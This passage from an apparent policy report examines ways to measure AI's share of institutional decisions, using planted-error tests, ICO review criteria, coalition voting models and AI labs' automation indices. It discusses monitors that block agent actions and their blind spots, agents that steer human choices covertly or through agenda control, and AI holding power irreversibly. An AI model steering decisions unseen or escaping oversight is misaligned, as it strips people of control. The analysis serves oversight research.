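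*Counting the Bandages* (2026) comes closer to a detection rate, though it used AI models as the reviewers. In one experiment, the system that drafted the briefs made errors in 30% of them. When reviewers knew this, they looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figure through to the client. When the researchers told them the error rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%). If 12 of those briefs contained an error, as the 30% rate implies, the reviewers caught three. The difference came entirely from less checking. People may behave differently, but an employer should at least be sure that a tool is 97% accurate before telling staff so.

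*Counting the Bandages* cites research showing that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect mistakes. This can happen when the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. It can also happen when they are more frequent, because people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. If a system errs once in 500 cases and the tester raises this to one in ten, reviewers will probably become more alert than in ordinary work.

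Planting only a few errors avoids this problem but gives a less certain answer. A standard statistical rule is that if no failures occur in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still miss up to 10% of similar ones. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same rule to the system itself. An organisation needs about 300 error-free audits of a given kind of task to justify dropping review where a 1% error rate would be acceptable.

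### Predicting and explaining the output

Another approach is to test whether reviewers understand the system. A tester can hide the system's recommendation and ask the reviewer to predict it, or ask which fact in the file would change the recommendation if it were different. A good reviewer predicts correctly on a mix of easy and hard cases and names facts that do affect the output. A poor one does no better than guessing the most common answer. This can be hard to spot on ordinary files, because if a system approves 90% of claims, a reviewer who always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time. The tester should therefore choose equal numbers of approvals and refusals.

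Testing whether reviewers can predict an AI system's outputs does not prove whether their approval is real. A fraud investigator may have no idea which account the system will flag next and still investigate each one thoroughly. Some systems are useful because they find things people would miss. A clerk may also know exactly whom the system will reject but have no power to stop it.

Asking reviewers to explain their approval is a weak test if they have already seen the system's reasons and can repeat them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that AI explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong outputs, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In a randomised study described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the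 effect.

A better procedure is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Boudreaux similarly lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. The procedure also leaves a record of when the AI changed somebody's mind, which is the kind of evidence that one of Colorado's draft standards would have accepted. But the procedure takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so most offices could use it only for a sample of cases.

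### Asking the reviewers

Another test is to ask reviewers whether their approval is real. It is a good sign if they can describe recent cases in which they disagreed with the system and what happened next. Warning signs include reviewers saying that they have no time to read the files or that a manager would object if they overrode too many recommendations. These answers can explain a low score on the other tests.

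An admission of rubber-stamping deserves more weight than a denial, because staff have little reason to invent something that makes them look careless, while a denial may be sincere but wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people given fluent AI assistance felt they understood well but learned the least. Boudreaux expects that losing agency to AI might not feel like a loss but like "a convenience, a relief". If he is right, satisfaction could rise while real control fell. An anonymous survey is useful for finding pressure and fear, but it should not be an institution's only evidence that its reviewers are effective.

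### When relying on AI gives people more control

AI can give people more control, as it did when it let Boudreaux build his own software. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish such uses from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, AI's share of coding would be 100%, but people would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense.

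The post recommends supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job or sector. It suggests three signs of disempowerment: people become less able to predict how a system will behave, they report feeling disempowered, or they rubber-stamp its decisions. To detect rubber-stamping, it proposes planting examples that the human overseer should flag. It also considers formal measures of power, which roughly capture how many different goals a person could achieve, but warns against reading them too simply, since someone with a remote control for the universe has little power if they don't know what the buttons do.

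The post's comparison of two artists is more helpful in practice. An artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, while producing art by prompting current AI is closer to picking from what the system offers. A commenter adds that a programming language that manipulates sound waves directly can produce any sound, but a piano gives most people much more musical control. The contrast between the artists also applies to office work. One official may tell an AI system what a letter must achieve and send back drafts that fail, while another picks the best of three letters whose purpose the system also chose. Both letters count as AI-written, but only the first official set the aim.

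This is a good reason not to treat adoption as disempowerment, but it does not address Kulveit and colleagues' worry that institutions will stop needing people. A company could give every remaining programmer more control over their work while employing a tenth as many, and those programmers would sound cheerful in interviews. Reports therefore have to give the number of people still taking part in decisions alongside any measure of how much control each of them has.

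Another commenter accepts that planted errors would probably catch many failures of oversight, but notes that they mostly test for failures that testers expect and can easily define. They also miss institutional incentives. An organisation may refuse to act on a correct warning because it fears liability, or may act too slowly. For example, a benefits officer might pass the test by flagging every planted error, while claimants still receive the wrong amount because the legal department blocks corrections that might invite claims for compensation.

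An auditor could follow real cases that reviewers flagged, and report how many led to a correction and how long it took. This would show whether the institution acts on the judgement of the people it calls its decision-makers, though not how many errors they failed to flag. Extending the test with planted cases to measure this would help little, because the tester has to withdraw those cases before they have consequences.

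### What the UK regulator asks for

UK law now makes the quality of human review a legal question. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March, the regulator gives five criteria for the person involved. They should:

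- assess the decision at a point when their review can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and helping to design the system does not count. The organisation should record how the reviewer took part. The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who reviews the data from an automated clocking-in system before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

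Human review after a decision has a different legal role from approval beforehand. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls the later review "human intervention", which people can request once an automated decision has affected them. If a bank reverses an automated refusal on appeal, anyone counting its decisions should still record the original refusal as automated.

The criteria include no minimum review time, target override rate or planted-error test. An employer can document a manager's authority and training fairly easily, but the 44 physicians had both and still did worse when given flawed advice. It is harder to document whether a manager really assessed a case and considered the relevant data. An employer could meet the ICO's demand for records with a ticked box, but adding the results of planted-error tests would be far more convincing.

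The law also affects how honest organisations are likely to be. UK employers can admit that a hiring decision is solely automated if they apply safeguards, such as a right to contest it, although the rules are stricter for sensitive data. EU law allows such decisions only under narrower exceptions, so a company there has more reason to claim that a person decided. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated suspensions and deactivations of drivers' accounts. Uber has appealed. Having an employee click "approve" would probably not have helped, because nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be sufficient, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*.

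The UK guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

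AI agents will make it harder to meet the demand for review of every decision. In October the ICO asked organisations for evidence on how they manage agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) lists human approval for high-risk actions among the emerging controls that the ICO cites. Such approval covers only part of an agent's work. If a benefits agency's AI agent needed permission to stop someone's payments but not to reduce them, every reduction that significantly affected a claimant would still be solely automated under the draft guidance.

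## Turning classified decisions into a figure

Once an institution has listed its decisions and recorded AI's role in each, it can calculate the share delegated to AI with simple arithmetic. The example here is a hypothetical benefits agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year.

| Decision | Number a year | Value of each | Total value | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 60,000 | €100 | €6 million | AI alone |
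| New claims | 39,000 | €2,000 | €78 million | AI recommends, staff confirm |
| Contracts | 1,000 | €50,000 | €50 million | Officials, without AI |
| All | 100,000 | | €134 million | |

The strictest counting rule includes only the decisions that AI makes alone. If AI makes A of N decisions alone, the *automated share* is

A / N.

For the agency, that is 60,000 / 100,000, or 60%. To weight by money, the agency replaces each count with the total value of the decisions counted and gets €6 million / €134 million, or 4.5%.

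Both figures are correct, but either would mislead alone. A newspaper could report that AI runs most of the agency, and the agency could reply that AI controls less than 5% of its money. The agency should publish the table with the two percentages, because it settles this argument and takes up little more room than they do.

The two figures also respond differently when the agency delegates more decisions to AI. If it lets AI decide half of the new claims alone next year, the automated share rises from 60% to 79.5% by count and from 4.5% to 33.6% by money. A reader who followed only the count would see a steady increase and miss when AI began to control large sums.

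### Adding the approvals that nobody checked

The automated share treats all 39,000 confirmed claims as human decisions. The effective share moves some of them to AI's side, and the agency can use a planted-error test to estimate how many. If R is the number of AI recommendations that staff confirm and d is the fraction of planted errors they catch, the effective share is

(A + (1 − d)R) / N.

If staff catch 30% of the planted errors, the formula attributes 70% of confirmations, or 27,300 claims, to AI. Adding the 60,000 renewals brings AI's share to 87.3% of all decisions. By value, AI's share is €6 million plus 70% of €78 million, which is €60.6 million or 45.2% of the total.

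The effective share depends heavily on the catch rate. It would equal the automated share if staff caught every error, and would be 99% by count and 62.7% by money if they caught none. Each ten-point increase in the catch rate lowers the effective share by 3.9 points by count and 5.8 points by money.

The effective share also shows that automating a rubber-stamped decision changes less than it appears to. When the agency hands half of the claims to AI, the automated share rises by 19.5 points. The effective share rises by only about 6 points, from 87.3% to 93.2%, because the formula had already attributed 70% of those claims to AI.

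Using the catch rate this way is a simplification because it assumes that staff properly checked 30% of the claims and ignored the rest. The same test result could come from an office where staff read every file carefully but missed 70% of the errors because they were hard to see. Those staff would need better information, not more time or a warning about their conduct, yet the formula gives 87.3% in both cases. Review times would help distinguish the two.

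The formula also takes a rate measured on wrong recommendations and applies it to all confirmations, most of which are presumably right. Staff who open only the files that look odd may catch 30% of the errors while examining far fewer than 30% of the claims, which would make the effective share too low. Staff may also check large claims more closely than small ones, so an agency would need a separate catch rate for each size of claim before weighting the result by money.

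A small test adds sampling error. If the agency plants 50 errors and staff catch 15, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 19% to 44%. The effective share could then be from 82% to 92% by count and from 37% to 52% by money. That sample is too small to justify the decimal in 87.3%, and if the agency announced a fall from 87% to 84% the next year, the change would probably be noise.

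### Decisions with no wrong answer

Planted errors can test a reviewer only where a recommendation can be wrong. Many decisions have several defensible answers, and a reviewer who accepts the AI's choice among them makes no mistake that a test could detect.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* measured AI's influence on decisions of this kind. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse data with an AI coding agent and then recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. On four analytical choices and the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know about its assigned preference.

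On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, because the coin toss decided which side the agent took. To estimate AI's influence, suppose the agent settles a fraction q of the choices and participants make the rest exactly as they would have without it. They will still agree with the agent on half of the rest, so total agreement is q + (1 − q)/2. Setting this equal to 86% gives q = 72%, which matches the 72-percentage-point effect the trial reports.

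This method avoids the weakness that the US Chamber of Commerce found in Colorado's presumption, because the coin toss separates influence from agreement. It also shows at which stage the agent influenced the outcome. The agent's preference about the final recommendation shifted that recommendation by only 17 points, which could be chance with 50 participants. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An organisation that recorded only who chose the final recommendation would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence. The participants largely missed it too. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% ever mentioned the agent when justifying their choices.

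The prediction result comes from an exploratory analysis. An expert also gives up very little by accepting a defensible option, so people might resist more when they disagree strongly. A benefits agency could use coin tosses for choices such as which of two suitable training courses to offer a claimant, but not for claims that it legally must grant.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a more general measure that needs no planted errors or coin tosses. It uses information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to an outcome, comparing the uncertainty about the outcome with the uncertainty that remains once the automation's part is known. If staff always do what the system recommends, no uncertainty remains and their contribution is zero.

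If the agency's system recommends approving half of the claims, and staff overrule 5% of its recommended approvals and 5% of its recommended denials, the outcome has one bit of uncertainty before the recommendation is known and about 0.29 bits after. The human contribution is therefore 29%. This figure does not measure whether the overrides were sensible, since a clerk who ignored the system and tossed a coin for every claim would score 100%.

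Douer and Meyer applied the model to autonomous weapons and found that people often contribute little even when they have major functions. They conclude that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. Their later experiment, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), gave people classification systems of varying ability. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both what participants contributed and how responsible they felt. These participants apparently judged their own part better than the practitioners in the Anthropic trial did, perhaps because advice is easier to recognise as advice when it comes from a classifier than when it comes from an agent that acts like a colleague.

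The 2018 model assumes that the person and the system each behave consistently over time and that the analyst fully knows the characteristics of both. Few agencies know that much about their own staff. The catch-rate formula is cruder, but an agency can compute it after a week of testing.

### Counting the groups that can settle a decision

All these measures estimate AI's share of each decision. This works better for a clerk considering a recommendation than for a board, court or parliament, where several members decide together. Moon and Boudreaux designed their model for groups, drawing on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions.

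Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics based on *decisive coalitions*, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The metrics describe how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

On a five-seat board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them. The next table shows what happens as AI systems take seats.

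| AI seats | AI's share of seats | Minimal coalitions with at least one AI | Minimal coalitions with no AI | Minimal coalitions with no human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 6 of 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 10 of 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, AI holds 40% of the seats but belongs to nine of the ten minimal coalitions. That count overstates the AI members' power, because the three human members can still pass anything they agree on, while the two AI members need a human vote to pass anything. Adding a third AI seat matters far more, although it raises the middle column only from nine to ten. The three AI members can then pass anything they agree on without a human, and the two human members need an AI vote. The last two columns record this change, and a board that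 publishes only two numbers should publish those.

The result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose the board needs four votes out of five to change its charter. If AIs hold two of the seats, all five minimal coalitions include an AI. The three humans still have a majority and can run the company day to day, but if removing a board member also takes four votes, they can't remove either AI member unless one of the AI members agrees. Boudreaux makes a similar point in his interview with RAND, where he says a loss of human control might be irreversible because AI systems that held power would have to decide to give it back.

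### Three ways for people to lose influence

Moon and Boudreaux identify three pathways by which AI reduces human agency, and each changes the board in a different way.

*Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people take part. If two directors retire from a five-member board and the board does not replace them because AI now does their committee work, any two of the remaining three directors form a majority. The smallest decisive coalition shrinks from three members to two, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three. Every member is still human, so a measure of AI's share of seats would stay at zero.

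*AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power themselves, as in the table. Few boards are likely to give an AI system a formal vote soon, but the same reasoning applies wherever a procedure requires an AI system's agreement. For example, a payment that needs both a manager's signature and a fraud system's clearance has one minimal coalition, consisting of the manager and the system.

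The third pathway is the agenda control that an AI system gains by filtering options, which requires no seat on the board.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every group that can settle anything must then include that whole coalition, and the support of anyone outside it never changes the outcome. They suggest monitoring how far an institution is from this end state.

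The end state describes concentrated power, which is not quite the same as humans losing power. A company with one human owner who decides everything has already reached it. So has a board of five people who must all agree, since its only minimal coalition is the entire board. A board of five AI members voting independently would still have ten minimal coalitions and look no closer to the end state than a human board does. Monitoring the distance to the end state therefore only makes sense alongside the third metric, the composition of the coalitions. It also matters whether the final coalition includes a human, who could still block decisions but not make them alone.

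### When AI members vote alike

The table treats the two AI seats as independent, but two systems built on the same model may well vote together. If they always do, they act as one member with two votes, and only four minimal coalitions remain: the AI pair with any one of the three humans, or the three humans together. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which a given member completes the majority. The AI pair does so in half of the orders, giving it 50% of the power, compared with a combined 40% for two independent AI members.

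An experiment on language suggests that similar AI systems can have influence disproportionate to their numbers. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed people and AI agents in groups that had to develop a shared description of an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, participants described the shape to a randomly chosen partner, saw the partner's description and learned how similar the two were. Agents contributed 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary when they made up a third of the group, and all of its underlying concepts when they made up three quarters. The agents' descriptions started out more alike than the humans' and changed less, so the humans gradually moved towards them.

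The agents' influence depended on their instructions as well as their number. With agents still making up a third of the group, the researchers told some of them to hold more firmly to their own descriptions, and the agents' influence on concepts, relative to their influence on words, more than doubled. This ratio fell by about 43% when the instruction was to adopt more from partners. A weaker model also had less influence.

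Describing a shape matters much less than voting on a budget, and nobody in the game had authority over anyone else. Board members with opposed interests might be harder to sway. Still, a coalition count would have given the firm and accommodating agents the same score, so a board that appointed AI members would need to disclose their models and instructions.

### An AI without a seat

Suppose instead that people hold all five seats on the board. The directors must choose one of ten possible sites for a new hospital, and an AI system cuts the list to two before they meet. All ten minimal coalitions consist of humans, and the minutes will record the decision as a free vote.

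The system may still control the result without casting a vote. Suppose each director has a clear ranking of the sites and votes honestly. The system can get a particular site chosen by pairing it with one that a majority likes less. This fails only for a site that would lose to all nine others, and there can be at most one such site, because two would each have to lose to the other. A system with the directors' rankings could therefore produce at least nine of the ten possible results.

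This can happen without any intent on the system's part. A ranking tool that overestimates the cost of a certain kind of land will keep dropping the same sites, and the directors will never learn that they might have preferred one of them. RAND's interview with Boudreaux describes this as the subtlest of the three mechanisms, since people don't know about the options that AI has excluded.

One way to include the AI in the coalition count is to count everyone whose agreement a site needs to win. A site needs a place on the AI's list and three votes, so each minimal coalition consists of three directors and the AI. The AI belongs to all ten coalitions, although its share of seats is zero. If the directors can ask for the full list and sometimes do, they can choose a site without the AI, and the minimal coalitions are again the original ten, which contain only directors. If they have the right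 to ask but never use it, the AI still belongs to all ten.

Requiring one fixed option on every list limits the system's power. If "build nothing" must always be one of the two, the AI can bring about only sites that a majority prefers to building nothing. Repeated votes can weaken that protection. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, by Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, studies a legislature in which a human agenda setter makes a series of proposals, each against whatever won the previous vote. It finds that under fairly broad conditions the setter gets its favourite policy whatever the starting point, even if the voters think ahead. An AI system that shortlists sites may lack that setter's definite goals and knowledge of what the voters want. But a board that lets the same system suggest revisions after each vote should expect the system's influence to grow.

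So far there is little evidence that organisations formally hand over their agendas to AI. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge research ideas, cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This is reassuring about formal delegation, but agents could still influence the agenda in smaller ways, for instance when an agent proposes five experiments and a researcher picks one. In *rTaste*'s test, agents proposed five inexpensive experiments from a recent paper.

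A decision share can miss agenda control as easily as a seat count can. If the board counts only the final vote and only decisions that AI makes alone, AI's share is zero. If the board used the six roles described earlier, it would record the hospital decision under "filters options". To learn how much the filtering mattered, someone would have to keep the eight discarded sites and sometimes show the directors all ten. The system had saved the directors time if they nearly always chose one of its two sites, but had been making part of the decision for them if they often chose one of the other eight.

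### What the model needs in order to work

The coalition model measures power better than a count of seats or decisions. When AI gains a third seat on a five-seat board, the model shows a change of control, while a seat count shows another rise of 20 points. The model also separates the ability to act from the ability to block, which a percentage cannot do. Because it accounts for removing people as well as adding AI, it can detect a board that shrinks while AI's formal share stays at zero.

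It does this by assuming that the analyst knows the decision rule. Boards and parliaments write their rules down, but organisations make many of their decisions without a written rule. A manager may have to win over a finance director who has no formal veto, and a committee may approve whatever its chair has already settled. An analyst who used only the rulebook would identify the wrong coalitions. The number of coalitions can also become unwieldy. An assembly of 51 members under majority rule has about 250 trillion minimal coalitions. A formula handles that easily if all votes are equal, but not if members vote in factions that shift from one subject to the next.

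Rubber-stamping also distorts the coalition model's results. Under the benefits agency's rules, the clerk who confirms a claim can decide it either way, so the clerk alone is decisive and all 39,000 claims count as under human control, as they did in the automated share. To correct this, the analyst has to know how often clerks use that power, which again requires planted errors or a similar test. The coalition model can replace the formula for the effective share only where the people with votes use their judgement.

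Most institutions keep only part of the data. They have minutes, lists of who may sign what, and records of votes, but rarely the options that a system discarded or any evidence of what a member thought before reading the AI's advice. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model that scores a member's responsibility for a particular outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make that member's action decisive. In a vote of three to two, each member of the majority scores 1. In a unanimous vote of five, two others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each member scores one third. A board could compute this from its minutes. Douer and Meyer object that the score applies only in retrospect, to one known outcome, and that people and machines mostly do interdependent jobs instead of casting interchangeable votes.

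People can also keep the formal power to overrule AI after losing the ability to use it. The three humans on the board with two AI seats could outvote the AI members, but they may no longer have staff who can prepare a budget without them. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly includes the loss of practical ways to contest or replace AI systems among the things that would make delegation dangerous. The benefits agency could test this by timing staff as they decide a few hundred claims without the system. If each claim took an hour, all 39,000 would need roughly 25 full-time staff, and the agency could compare that with the number it still employs.

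Nobody appears to have published an application of the RAND model to a real institution. In June 2026, RAND was still developing its agency audits. The same month, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) called for research towards a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within military AI alone, so two months after its publication the model had not become a common standard. Moon and Boudreaux describe their metrics as applicable to a wide variety of decision-making processes, but for now that claim is only about the mathematics. A company board would be an easy place to try the model if it had a written voting rule, a few AI-prepared shortlists and a secretary willing to keep the discarded options.

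## Gathering the data inside one organisation

Calculating a decision share requires numbers that only the institution can supply, such as how many decisions its AI systems made alone and how often staff confirmed a recommendation. AI developers are the best starting point because the most detailed proposal for collecting such numbers and the first published share both concern them.

AI's part in AI research also affects whether people can supervise that research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can increase the need, because agents work faster than people and produce more code and experiments to review. It can also reduce the oversight available, because researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge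 they need to notice errors. If a company employs far fewer researchers, a handful of people may decide whether to develop and release dangerous capabilities. Automation could also narrow the gap, since agents leave fuller logs than people do and could give researchers more time for checking. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, notes that some observers regard AI's role in AI research as just ordinary research software with new features.

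### Asking about AI when someone signs

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, five of which relate most directly to delegated decisions. The paper rates each one for feasibility and for sensitivity, meaning how much the data could reveal that a company would rather keep private.

| What the company records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
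| What AI systems may do, and with whose approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate |

The first row comes closest to a decision share. Staff would fill in a survey about decisions such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. For each decision, they would tick every statement that applies:

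- AI generated the initial options that people chose from.
- AI provided analysis that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- AI made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes.
- AI raised a risk or concern that changed the decision.

Staff would then rate how crucial the AI system was and describe any human oversight of it. Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into existing approvals, such as the sign-off for a training run. Staff would answer while they still remember what happened, and the company would have a form for every decision on its list.

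Collecting the answers is fairly simple, but feasibility is rated low because the company must first agree which decisions are high-stakes and how to judge AI's part in them. The answers will also be subjective. Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, or without meaning to, as most participants apparently did in the trial that set an AI agent's preferences by coin toss.

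A more basic problem is that the survey has no box for decisions that AI makes alone, because a person must fill in the form. Its boxes cover informing, drafting, recommending and supplying options. Decisions about small training runs would drop out of the survey as soon as the company stopped requiring a signature for them.

### Permission lists

A *permission list* records the actions an AI system may take and the human approval each one needs. At an AI developer, the actions might include changing the code that runs a live product, starting a training run, deploying a model and opening sensitive data. For each action, the company would state the default rule, which could be that no approval is needed, and any important exceptions.

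Companies that use agents already have to set rules for them, such as which systems they can log in to. The extra work is collecting those rules from different teams into a list and keeping it current. A detailed list would help an attacker find weak points, so Chan and colleagues consider a summary less sensitive. For instance, a company could reveal that its agents cannot change live code without approval, but not which controls stop them.

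Many of the paper's metrics detect automation only after it has happened. A permission list can give earlier notice, because a company normally has to give an agent permission to start training runs before the agent starts any. If the list shows that agents no longer need approval for runs costing up to $1 million, a reader learns of the change before the first such run appears in the accounts.

But practice may differ from the policy the list describes. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. The list also doesn't show how often agents use each permission. If a company lets agents deploy models but its staff have never asked one to, it has delegated less than its list suggests.

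### Time, defects and spending

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time, using software that sorts whatever is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. The company would report the mean and median share of time for each activity. A shift from writing code to instructing agents would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent reviewing AI output would show how much effort people put into oversight.

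Review hours need to be read alongside the amount of work that agents produce. If researchers spend ten hours a week on review all year while agents triple their output, total review time stays the same, but each piece of work gets a third as much on average. Software that measures these hours by monitoring screens would also miss mental effort and any thinking that people do away from their desks, and some employees will object to it.

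Defect records show more directly whether review works. For a random sample of AI-generated code changes and analyses, the company would record who reviewed each one, how much AI helped with the review, which defects were found, how serious they were and when they were found. If reviewers found 40 defects in a sample and another ten emerged after release, review caught at most 80% of them, and less if some defects remain undiscovered. These records complement tests with planted errors because they cover mistakes made in real work.

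Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work is harder. Reviewers find defects, so reviewed code can look worse than unreviewed code. Companies also tend to review their riskiest work most closely. One solution is to choose at random which low-risk changes get a full review, then put all the low-risk changes, reviewed or not, through the same later tests. Chan and colleagues also warn that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in complicated work such as a scientific paper.

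The last measure, the capital share, needs only the accounts:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

Capital share is the easiest of the five measures to collect, but the least informative about who makes decisions. A company that spends $60 million on computing for research and $40 million on its researchers, with no other costs, has a capital share of 60%. The share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. But it would rise to 75% if the price of computing doubled, even with the same people and agents doing the same work. Larger training runs would raise it too.

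### Why companies might report in confidence

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of these measures, including the survey on high-stakes decisions and the capital share. Published answers about a training run or the division of computing power could reveal a company's strategy to its rivals. Confidentiality might also make the answers more honest, since researchers could admit that AI effectively chose their next project without the admission becoming public.

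Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry, though this protects each company's figure less well when there are only a few companies. If three developers average 40%, a developer whose own figure is 60% can work out that the other two average 30%. With two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure. An industry average can also conceal the company that has delegated most, which is probably the one governments most need to know about.

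A government would still depend on what the companies told it. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate automation because it fears intervention. They suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or run the surveys themselves under a standard procedure.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published figures on AI's part in the company's research, the oversight of its agents and its use of computing power. The figure for research, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, is based on tasks instead of decisions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories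 at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels of automation.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, and runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), people supervise instead of directing closely. An AL5 system would need no human involvement to find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

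Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that 1% of the work was at AL4 in March. That share rose to 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3 and none had reached AL5, so roughly two thirds was at AL3.

None of this shows who made the decisions. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to test whether removing duplicate text from the training data improves a model. Claude writes the code, runs the experiment and reports a small improvement, and the researcher decides whether to adopt the change. The task would probably count as AL4 because Claude did most of it, but Claude's role in the decision was only to inform or recommend.

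Anthropic also used its own models as judges. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most because so much of the work is just below it. If the judge had wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true AL4 share would be about 19%. That would be a large error in the share, but most of the rise would remain. The judge would have had to misrate more than a quarter of the AL3 tasks as AL4 to produce the whole rise. This assumes that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

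A company copying the index would also have to decide how much each category of task counts. If it weighted them equally, naming an experiment could count as much as choosing which model to train. Weighting by hours would fix that problem, but would give little weight to a decision that takes five minutes and commits half the company's computing power.

Anthropic used a much finer unit to measure oversight. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company analysed more than a billion "agent decisions" from August, and that its automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000 in the month, before the agent could act. If Anthropic calculated its decision share from these small steps, AI would account for nearly 100%, since its staff cannot have made anything like a billion decisions. The blocking rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because it does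 not show how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI published its own account eleven days earlier, using different units. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each equal to eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the human total. Agents now supplied about three quarters of the combined total by running time, but this share cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26% because an hour in which an agent runs under close direction counts the same as an hour in which it leads.

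eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. The ratio also depends on how fast the agents work. If a new model did the same tasks in half the time, the ratio would fall to 1.55 even though OpenAI had delegated just as much work.

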